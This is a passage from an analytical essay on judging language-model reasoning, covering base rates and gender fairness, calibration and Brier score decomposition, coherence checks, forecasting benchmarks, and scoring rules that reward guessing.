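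They tested this with simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 appears over 100 times as often on the internet as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sequences of words, but only 13% when they were unlikely ones.

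Leaning towards likely text can be a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Suppose a model can't carry out the shift reliably, and its attempt at one word gives 20 to 1 evidence for a rare word over a common one. If the common word appears 100 times as often in ordinary text, then by Bayes' rule it is the better guess, at odds of 5 to 1. Guessing it will be right five times out of six with ordinary messages, but will usually fail with messages that the researchers chose for being unlikely. The model would then be giving the right weight to a base rate from the wrong environment, whereas people who get the cab problem wrong give the base rate too little weight.

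However, this defence assumes the model has to guess. Anyone who can count through the alphabet can decode the message exactly, without knowing which words are common. So the habit is reasonable only for a system that can't do the steps reliably, and it should matter less as models get better at them.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens on unlikely answers. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letter of each word, but using the second letter took far more tokens, a difference that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

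The 2023 study left out the training that comes after next-word prediction. In the later study, McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full explanation must cover every kind of training a system has had. Itzhak and colleagues, cited by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, found that later training to follow instructions and please human raters could create or strengthen some cognitive biases.

### Which environment?

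At least four environments could be relevant to a model, and they can favour different answers to the same question.

| Environment | What counts as success | What it favours when someone asks where whales have their gills |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | predicting the next word | probably a part of the body, since answers to such questions usually name one |
| Reward in later training | a rater's approval or a correct final answer | a correction if the raters know about whales, but perhaps a confident location if they don't |
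| The test | matching the answer key | pointing out that whales have no gills |
| Deployment | helping the person who asked | a correction for a pupil, but perhaps a location for a novelist inventing a sea monster |

Ecological rationality judges a model's reasoning by how well it fits the environment where the model is deployed. A mistake is still a mistake there, even if fit to the training text explains it. McCoy and colleagues make a similar comparison with the human taste for fatty food, which helped people when such food was scarce and now harms those who can buy it whenever they like. A high-fat diet isn't rational for a patient with heart disease just because it would have suited their ancestors.

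A benchmark is also an environment, and its designers choose what to reward. In the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, two copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In one part, the copies play once, and betrayal earns a high rationality score. In another, they play repeatedly with no fixed end, and the score depends on how well they do together. There are good theoretical reasons for the difference, but a model that always cooperates will look irrational in the first part and rational in the second. Its low score in the one-shot game may not matter to someone who wants an assistant to work with colleagues.

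*Moving LLM evaluation forward* (2025) applies Gigerenzer's argument about realistic tasks to models and recommends tests that reflect a model's intended use. This advice is harder to follow for a general assistant because its users ask about everything from recipes to chemotherapy. A realistic sample could also miss rare but dangerous questions. If one question in 1,000 has a premise that could get someone hurt, a random sample of 200 questions has an 82% chance of including none of them.

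### When base rates and fairness conflict

Success in deployment can involve more than accuracy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used base rates about men and women in their own judgments but condemned a person for doing the same.

In one task, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. With no other information, GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude gave 67%. The researchers then told the models that the man, or in other trials the woman, had recently performed surgery. Both models' estimates shifted strongly towards that person being the doctor, as Bayes' rule requires.

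In another task, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The models rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the main experiment, they gave these ratings shortly after making their own estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant.

| | Typical ratings of Person X |
|---|---|
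| People | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 |

When the researchers asked the models to divide imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought both people were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about the same amount in both cases.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, as Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji did when they found the same pattern in people in 2019. But the models' other answers suggest a different explanation. In at least 99% of trials in the hospital task, the models gave exactly 0% as the chance that a nurse performs surgery. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would have to be the doctor, and the base rate for men and women would be irrelevant. The man and the woman would then be equally likely to be doctors, and Person X would be wrong.

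The result changes if some nurses perform surgery. Suppose 50% of doctors and 5% of nurses do, and that the man initially has a 70% chance of being a doctor and the woman 30%. Learning that each performs surgery raises the man's chance to 0.35/0.365, or about 96%, and the woman's to 0.15/0.185, or about 81%, so Person X would be right.

This explanation works less well for the researchers' other examples. The models also condemned Person X for saying that a man who had carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same. Plenty of people who aren't butchers have carved a pig, so the base rate should still matter. People judged Person X less harshly in these cases than in the one about doctors, but the models didn't. The models' responses look more like a general tendency to reject claims that compare men and women than judgments about each case.

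The habit could still be useful. A hospital assistant that assumed women in scrubs were nurses would insult many doctors, and the hospital might reasonably want it to treat everyone alike. Expected utility theory allows this, because the assistant can believe that a man is somewhat more likely to be the doctor and still refuse to act on that belief if a wrong guess would do enough harm. But the assistant should then be able to rate a claim as accurate but unfair to act on. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness every time and for accuracy 99.6% of the time, so its ratings show almost no sign of that distinction.

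Vitali and Banaji predicted that Claude would be harsher, because its developer, Anthropic, trains it on an explicit list of values. Claude was harsher, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the result is only weak evidence that this training was the cause.

### Using models to describe people's environment

Language models can also help researchers study whether human judgment suits its environment. This requires knowing what problems people face, and counting them by hand is slow. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) instead had Claude 2 write thousands of realistic problems, such as predicting a person's weight from their calorie intake.

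About 75% of the relationships in these problems were linear, and most of those sloped upwards. The researchers trained a separate neural network on the problems so that it could learn a new one from a few examples. They called the method ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference", and compared it with people in 15 experiments.

Many of the same things were easy or hard for ERMI as for people. For example, both learned rising lines more easily than falling ones. ERMI often predicted individual choices better than established psychological models did, though sometimes only slightly. In one experiment on sorting objects into categories, it best explained the choices of an estimated 43% of people, compared with 41% for the next-best model.

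The researchers trained three versions of ERMI on different problems, and each learned a different way to weight the cues. When the problems listed the cues in order of importance, the network relied mostly on one cue, much like take-the-best. When every cue pointed in a known direction, it weighted the cues almost equally, like tallying. Without either kind of information, it used unequal weights. People had shown the same pattern in an earlier study. Networks trained on problems from a handwritten formula also showed it, so this result doesn't depend on the language model's problems being realistic.

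These results support the idea that human learning suits the problems people usually meet. They don't show that language models reason well, because Claude 2 only wrote the problems. When Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict what people would do, the models did worse than ERMI.

The argument may also be circular. Claude 2 learned from human writing, so the problems it generated may reflect people's expectations of the world more than the world itself. A network trained on those expectations would naturally resemble people. The researchers partly answered this concern by comparing the generated problems with real data sets, which had similar statistics. But people also chose what to record in those data sets, and the data may not be typical of daily life.

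### Telling a heuristic from a memorised answer

If a model gives the usual human answer to the Linda problem, it may be using a rule that suits some environment, or it may be repeating an answer it has read. A correct answer could also come from either a rule or something the model has read.

One test is to change a problem's wording but keep its structure. Models made human-like mistakes on Hagendorff's new puzzles and Richardson's generated problems, which both do this, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. Jhang also cites a study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models made fewer conjunction errors when meaningless strings replaced the suggestive words, so those errors seem to have come from associations between words.

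Researchers can also keep most of a problem's wording but change its structure. In the original bat-and-ball problem, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the bat simply costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that has memorised the original solution will say 5. Binz and Schulz, whom Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite, found that small changes to familiar problems could make GPT-3 do much worse, probably because the originals were in its training data.

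Neither test shows that a rule is adaptive. For that, the model should use the rule more when it works and less when it doesn't. Jhang designed a test of this kind for anchoring. A model sees a number that is 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. In some trials the number comes from an unrelated random generator, and in others from a "reliable reference source". The anchoring index is

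ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

so it is 0 if the model ignores the numbers and 1 if its estimates move in full proportion to them. Suppose the true answer is 100, which makes the two numbers 150 and about 67. A model that estimates 110 and 95 after the random numbers has an index of 0.18. If it estimates 130 and 80 when the same numbers come from the reliable source, its index is 0.60. This model would be giving more weight to better evidence, although it should ignore the random number completely. A model that moved equally in both cases would just be drifting towards any number it saw. As Jhang points out, a model that already knows the answer can reasonably ignore both.

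Jhang also had models judge the parts of a conjunction both together and in separate sessions. This helps test the conversational defence, because a model is unlikely to read "bank teller" as "bank teller but not a feminist" if it can't see the other description. Any errors that remained in separate sessions would need another explanation, possibly random variation between answers.

A model might pass the anchoring test because it has learned to adjust more when it sees the words "reliable source". A harder test would leave out such labels and let the model discover which cues work, as Rieskamp and Otto did with people. Hagendorff and colleagues came close when they gave GPT-3 examples of solved puzzles before asking it a new one. On puzzles about machines making widgets, its accuracy rose from 2% to 92% after two examples. But the answer to those puzzles is always the length of time stated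 in the question, so GPT-3 could succeed by copying it. To tell copying from understanding, the researchers would have needed to add similar-looking puzzles whose answer isn't the stated time.

The best evidence about where a bias comes from would be an experiment in which researchers trained copies of one language model on texts that differed only in how often a cue was right, then tested whether each copy relied on the cue as much as it should. The three versions of ERMI provide this kind of comparison for small networks, which did adapt. None of these studies did the same with a language model. McCoy and colleagues compared tasks that are common on the internet with rare ones, but they couldn't change how common the tasks were.

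## What does good calibration show?

Calibration is a measure of correspondence, because checking it requires knowing what happened. Unlike a count of right answers, it applies to probabilities, so it shows whether claims that a model gives a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time. According to Matta and colleagues, it is the main test researchers use for language models' confidence. But a forecaster who knows very little can be perfectly calibrated, and one who is calibrated on one set of questions may not be on another.

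### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose it rains on 70% of days in some town. A forecaster who says 70% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Another forecaster says 90% on six days out of ten and 40% on the other four, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are far more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

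*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) credits Murphy, writing in 1973, with a way to separate these qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

We calculate the parts by grouping the days by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often it rained in that group. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often it rained in the group and how often it rains overall. Uncertainty is the share of rainy days times the share of dry days, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can change it.

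| What the forecaster says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 40%, and is right about both | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100% or 20% on those same days | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.172 |
| 0% before every wet day, 100% before every dry one | 1 | 0.21 | 1 |

The forecaster who says 100% or 20% is miscalibrated but still beats the one who always says 70%. His fault is also easier to fix, because anyone with a record of his forecasts can learn to read his 100% as 90% and his 20% as 40%. Relabelling can't help someone who gives the same forecast every day. The last row shows an extreme case from *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a forecaster who is always exactly wrong. He has the highest possible resolution because resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the days, regardless of direction.

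Many language models resemble the forecaster who says 100% or 20%. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* reports that the token probabilities of 15 chat models were consistently miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions. But in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. More accurate models separated right from wrong answers better, but they were no better calibrated.

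Calibration can also improve while a model gets worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that had extra training on human feedback. The retrained version had a slightly lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but the probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 59% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The test used only 200 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

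Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because the uncertainty term depends only on the events. If something happens 5% of the time, a person who always says 5% scores 0.0475, which looks much better than the skilled rain forecaster's 0.15. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two models only on questions that both answered and averaging the difference between their scores.

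### Calibrated on each question, incoherent across them

Suppose a model forecasts the weather for the same town. When someone asks whether it will rain, it always says 70%. When someone asks whether it will stay dry, it says 10% on six days out of ten and 60% on the other four, and both numbers match how often it stays dry on those days. The model is perfectly calibrated on each question, but its two probabilities add up to 80% on some days and 130% on others.

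The model can evidently tell the days apart but doesn't use that information when asked about rain. Checking its calibration on either question would never reveal this problem, but adding the two answers does so at once, without weather records.

The model can do this and still be calibrated because its totals average 100%. If they averaged anything else, it couldn't be calibrated on both questions, since every day is either wet or dry. Li and colleagues found this kind of error in Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities and, according to its developer, is trained for calibrated decisions. For texts that fitted exactly one of three labels, Jev's probabilities for the three added up to 114% on average. This shows, even without knowing the correct labels, that Jev must have been overestimating the probability of at least one of them.

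*OptimismBench* uses a similar check to look for a bias towards good outcomes. The researchers gave 16 models 60 fictional scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. They then calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

A model that gives 65% to success and 45% to failure has a skew of +10, which the researchers call optimistic. Fourteen models had positive skews, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 had a skew of −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a skew of −7.7.

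"Optimistic" seems the wrong word. The formula amounts to adding the two probabilities and subtracting 100, so it treats success and failure alike. A model that gave 45% to success and 65% to failure would also have a skew of +10. The skew would be zero for a model that gave every hopeless venture a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had a skew of +13.1 because its answers averaged above 50% for both success (57.3%) and failure (55.8%), which they describe as inflating both.

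The skew does show miscalibration. If the scenarios were real, the rates of success and failure would have to add up to 100%. GPT-5.4-mini's averages add up to 113.1%, so its answers to at least one of the two questions would be too high by an average of 6.5 points or more. This happened only when models had to estimate a probability. When a scenario stated the rate, they all repeated it correctly.

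The training that turns models into chat assistants seems to affect these totals a lot. After this training, the skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. The language of the question mattered much less than the choice of model.

Calibration would hardly reveal the benchmark's other common error, in which a model's probability moves the wrong way as the evidence gets stronger. The worst of the five models tested for this error made it in 47% of comparisons. If a model gives a founder with five years' experience a 41% chance and one with ten years' experience 40%, the order is wrong, but each number may be within a point or two of the truth.

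In addition to calibration, Matta and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability, stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer, and is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Their results give mixed support to their description of calibration and coherence as unrelated. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its average violation of the product rule on two-step questions by 41%. But in the 70-billion-parameter model, the extra training that improved calibration made these violations 15% worse.

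Their broader proposal still seems right, because each kind of check can catch errors that the other misses.

### Who chose the questions?

A person's calibration depends on which questions they are asked, just as the validity of the football-team cue depended on which German cities we included. Someone who relies on that cue and says "87%" each time is perfectly calibrated on all 83 cities but 39 points overconfident on the ten largest, even though their beliefs are the same in both cases.

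Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that much of the overconfidence psychologists had found in people came from how the questions were chosen. On a typical set of general-knowledge questions, their participants were right about 53% of the time but had an average confidence of about 67%. When the researchers instead drew German cities at random and asked which of two was larger, participants were right about 72% of the time and had an average confidence of about 71%. They explained the difference by arguing that quiz writers prefer surprising questions, on which usually reliable cues fail. Peter Juslin found a similar difference in 1994 between questions that people had picked and questions drawn at random.

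However, random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people which of two randomly chosen American states had the higher high-school graduation rate. People were right only about half the time, but their average confidence was about 66%. They relied too much on impressions of the states that were poor guides to graduation rates. So a biased choice of questions explains some overconfidence, but not all of it.

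Benchmark designers often select questions much more aggressively than quiz writers do. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, generally excludes those that leading models answered correctly when its designers tested them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a designer keeps only the 200 it missed, the model's accuracy on the new benchmark is zero and it looks 80 points overconfident, though the model hasn't changed. A different model would get some of the 200 right, but if it shares the first model's knowledge gaps, it will look overconfident too.

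This affects some of the evidence against language models. Matta and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI collected by looking for ones GPT-4 got wrong. The confidence a Qwen model stated in words had a calibration error of 0.778, where 1 is the worst possible. The error would probably be much lower on the questions people usually ask.

The selection only partly excuses the model. Many of these questions are visibly obscure, and a good forecaster would be less confident about an obscure fact than a famous one, but the Qwen model reported near certainty almost every time. It is fair to blame a model for missing signs of difficulty it could have detected, but not for failing to guess that someone had chosen the questions because models get them wrong.

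Even without such selection, one overall figure can hide large differences. *Zuse* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose overall calibration error was low. The error ranged from 0.007 to 0.091 across question sources and was highest on a Norwegian quiz. Changing the language of a familiar task affected calibration less than changing the task. The developers conclude that anyone who uses the model for a new task should check its calibration on that task.

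### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events avoid part of this problem, because nobody can select them by whether a model gets them wrong. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market, all about events settled after the models' training data ended. Nel gave the models only each question and its description, and instructed them to be calibrated.

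| Model | Correct | Average confidence | Reported calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.120 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 0.284 | 0.339 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 0.298 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 0.395 | 0.433 |

The calibration error here is the average gap without squaring. Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 had the largest error. That conclusion probably rests on GPT-5.2 misinterpreting the instructions, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes", even if the answer was "no". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. When it gave 90% or more, the event happened only 34% of the time, yet by Nel's separate count of errors, its answers at that level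 were wrong only 28% of the time. Both figures can be right only if GPT-5.2 often answered "no" and then gave its confidence in "no".

Comparing average confidence with the share of correct answers largely avoids this problem. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, Qwen3 by 16, and Claude by less than 5. All five models were still overconfident. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

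Claude's forecasts covered the whole range of probabilities, so we can split its Brier score using Nel's detailed figures. Uncertainty was 0.241, squared calibration error was 0.020, and resolution was 0.034. Perfect calibration would have improved its score only from 0.227 to about 0.207. Its bigger weakness was telling which events would happen, which isn't surprising for a model that couldn't read the news. Chance also makes calibration look worse in a sample this small. On 300 questions, a perfectly calibrated model making the same range of forecasts would still have an average calibration gap of about 0.06, half of Claude's.

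Later results are better. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), which also uses prediction-market questions, AI agents had low calibration error and resolution close to or above the market's. Market prices are also an imperfect standard. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that prices for political events on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides so that the systems can't copy them. Its score depends on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to the actual outcome, so it rewards both calibration and resolution. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI systems trailed a team of ten professionals by about 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between giving 50% and 61% to the right outcome. In spring 2026, the gap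 was only 1.25 points.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points between the two teams that summer, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The choice of AI systems also matters, since a team of all 274 AI entrants trailed by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different set of questions.

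The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the usual kinds of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of marking tests teaches models to make things up. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three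 different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. A model that guesses is therefore well suited to the environment in which developers test it, but badly suited to answering a patient's question about a drug, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than no answer.

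Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6.

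Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. Under ordinary marking, the model that guesses wins by 70 to 60. With the 75% threshold, which deducts 3 points per wrong answer, it loses 90 points for its 30 wrong answers and scores −20, while the other model still scores 60.

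Some evidence suggests that changing the reward changes how models behave. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The reward has to be the right size, though, or a model may avoid answering too often, as Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model did.

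The argument explains guessing more fully than it explains exaggerated confidence. If a marker grades only the answer, a model loses no points by guessing and adding that it is only 20% sure. Exaggerated confidence probably comes more from other parts of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, using a score based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This score is strictly proper, so the model does best by giving accurate probabilities. Later training often rewards a single good answer, regardless of the probability the model gave it.

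The evidence fits this explanation. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured models' confidence by sampling several answers, and found that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before later training, and much less closely afterwards.

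Even a model with perfect calibration of this kind can make many false statements. If it has no information about when someone was born, it should spread its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates. But when the software picks one and the model states it as fact, the answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated model that has had no later training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors only by declining to answer, and most of the benchmarks they examined give no credit for that.

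## Which standard fits which evaluation?

A model can be well calibrated but know little, or accurate but too expensive to run. An evaluator has to decide which faults matter, and researchers disagree about how. An example with three forecasters shows where their positions conflict.

### Three forecasters in a rainy town

Suppose it rains on 7 days out of 10. Every day, someone asks three forecasters for the probability of rain and, separately, for the probability of no rain. A always answers 0.5 to both questions. B always answers 0.7 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. C answers 0.8 for rain on days when it rains and 0.2 on days when it doesn't, and its two answers always add up to 1. C also costs 20 cents more per question than the others.

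| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two answers add up to 1? | yes | no, 1.1 | yes |
| Mean Brier score | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.04 |
| Average calibration gap on each question | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Extra cost per question | none | none | 20 cents |

A and C pass the coherence test. C is the most accurate, followed by B and then A. B is the best calibrated, because its 0.7 for rain is exactly right and its 0.4 for no rain is only 0.1 too high. If we pooled the two questions, A would look perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the claims it gives 50% come true.

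The cost changes the order again. C's score is 0.175 better than B's. If a full Brier point is worth $1 to the user, that improvement is worth 17.5 cents, less than the extra cost of C, so B is the better buy. At $10 a point, the improvement is worth $1.75 and C is the better buy.

If the forecasters have to trade at their stated probabilities, an opponent can guarantee a profit of 5 cents per dollar staked against B. When a Brier point is worth $1, B's advantage over C is 2.5 cents per question, or 5 cents a day, so C is the better choice if an opponent stakes more than a dollar a day. But correcting B costs less than switching to C. Changing B's answers to 0.65 and 0.35 removes the guaranteed profit and leaves its mean score almost the same, at 0.2125.

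Coherence protects a forecaster only from guaranteed losses. An opponent who knows how often it rains can buy rain tickets from A at 50 cents and make an average of 20 cents on each. Against B, the same opponent can make an average of at most 10 cents per ticket, by selling it no-rain tickets at 40 cents. So A is coherent but loses more than B to an informed opponent. *Cognitive Success* (Schurz and Hertwig, 2019) describes an extreme case, a gambler who keeps offering to bet at even odds that a fair die will land on six. She is coherent, but she loses an average of 67 cents per dollar and eventually her whole fortune.

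### Testing without an answer key

The strongest argument for testing coherence is that the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted to find mistakes in systems that are better than any human examiner, so they looked for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers.

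Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than people do. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 such positions and had Leela rate them on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.6% of them, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25. In another test, they found a position from a master-level game in which Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After they played the move Leela recommended, it lowered that chance to zero.

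The method also works where outcomes are hidden. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody finds out whether the suspect would have committed a crime on bail. But a longer criminal record shouldn't help a suspect get bail. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered versions. In 78 cases, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Such tests are also easy to extend. Andrews suggests using a second model to propose new problems based on how the first model did on earlier ones. In chess, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures with a targeted search as with random sampling.

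A failed coherence check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing shows even less, since a forecaster can pass every day without knowing anything about the weather. In language models, some checks track accuracy fairly well and others hardly at all, and correcting a model's inconsistencies doesn't reliably make it more accurate.

### Starting from the goal

Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, would begin with the reasoner's goal. He points out that Savage meant his axioms for "small worlds", in which we know every possible state of the world and every consequence of our actions. Gigerenzer concludes that the axioms are not a valid standard for problems outside small worlds, such as Savage's own examples of playing chess and planning a picnic. For such problems, he would judge a method by how accurate and fast it is and how little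 information it needs.

Arkes and colleagues turn this approach into four steps. The researcher identifies the goal, lists the available strategies, describes the environment, and works out when each strategy outperforms the others. The result is conditional advice, such as using take-the-best when a few cues matter far more than the rest.

A contest that Schurz and Hertwig describe shows why the conditions matter. Computer programs chose between gambles after sampling their payoffs. One program averaged the different payoffs it had seen, ignoring how often each occurred. Another estimated each gamble's expected value from the samples. On a scale where 100% means always choosing the better gamble, the first program scored 93.1% after five samples from each gamble, nearly as good as the second's 94.0%. After 50 samples, it was clearly worse, scoring 93.7% to the second's 99.3%.

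Gigerenzer's limit on the axioms seems too strict if we extend it to every kind of consistency. Savage used chess as an example of a problem too large for his axioms, yet consistency checks found real mistakes in chess engines' ratings. An engine can't examine all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ possible games, but it can give a position and its mirror image the same rating without doing so.

Arkes and colleagues also accept that coherence matters when it serves a goal. For example, some male fish watch their rivals fight to work out who is stronger. A fish that sees A beat B and B beat C can infer that A would beat C, and so avoid attacking A, the strongest.

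Another example is a study of DNA evidence in rape cases. When lawyers saw the evidence as conditional probabilities, only 13% correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA, compared with 68% when they saw it as counts. A court that always used conditional probabilities would treat defendants consistently, but most of the lawyers would get that estimate wrong. Always using counts would be just as consistent, so we have to know what the evidence is for to choose between the two formats.

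Starting from the goal also has a drawback, because someone has to know the environment and observe the results. If the climate changed and it rained on only half of all days, B's mean score would worsen to 0.275 and A would overtake it. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, treats changing environments as a dilemma for ecological rationality.

One approach is to track which methods are working and give them more weight. Schurz and Hertwig report a test on 1,514 Australian football matches, using predictions from 1,071 people. Weighting the predictions by past success scored 0.579 points per match, compared with 0.554 for the best individual. But this approach requires frequent results, and a method's past success may be a poor guide to how it will do after a sudden change.

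### Combining the standards

*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) concludes from the debate over human rationality that evaluators should test AI models in context. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* recommends assessing coherence, accuracy, the use of resources and fitness for a particular purpose. It also calls for a large benchmark of coherence, because most existing benchmarks measure only whether answers are true. Such a benchmark could help identify models that reach correct answers by faulty reasoning.

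This seems sensible, but a list of good qualities doesn't tell us which forecaster to choose. Schurz and Hertwig offer a single measure:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

A method's success is its applicability multiplied by its ecological validity. Applicability is the share of the intended questions that the method answers, and ecological validity is its average score on the questions it answers. Four systems for reasoning from rules with exceptions, such as "birds can fly", illustrate the measure. The most cautious had a validity of 0.92 but could answer only 1% of the questions, so its success was about 0.009. The boldest answered 22.9% but had a validity of only 0.08, for a success of 0.018. A system between these extremes did best, answering 10.5% with a validity of 0.47, for a success of 0.049.

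Schurz and Hertwig's measure correctly penalizes a method that is rarely useful. But if wrong answers lose no points, it rewards guessing, as ordinary test marking does. They let the scoring depend on the task, so an evaluator can avoid this by giving harmful mistakes a negative score, though someone still has to decide how harmful each mistake is.

The measure also treats cost mainly as a limit, because people can't apply a method that takes more effort than they can manage. If the user can afford C, its extra 20 cents doesn't count against it. Resource-rational scoring subtracts the cost directly, which makes it the best standard for choosing between a quick model and a slow one. However, the result depends on the exchange rate between accuracy and money, and it can go out of date quickly. If C's extra cost fell from 20 cents to 17, C would become the better buy even for someone who values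 a Brier point at $1.

Rich (2014), in *Comparing the axiomatic and ecological approaches to rationality*, puts the two older approaches into one formal framework and proves that they give matching judgments about the same situation. This suggests that some of the conflict comes from different descriptions of the situation. For example, whether B's inconsistency matters depends partly on whether an opponent is present.

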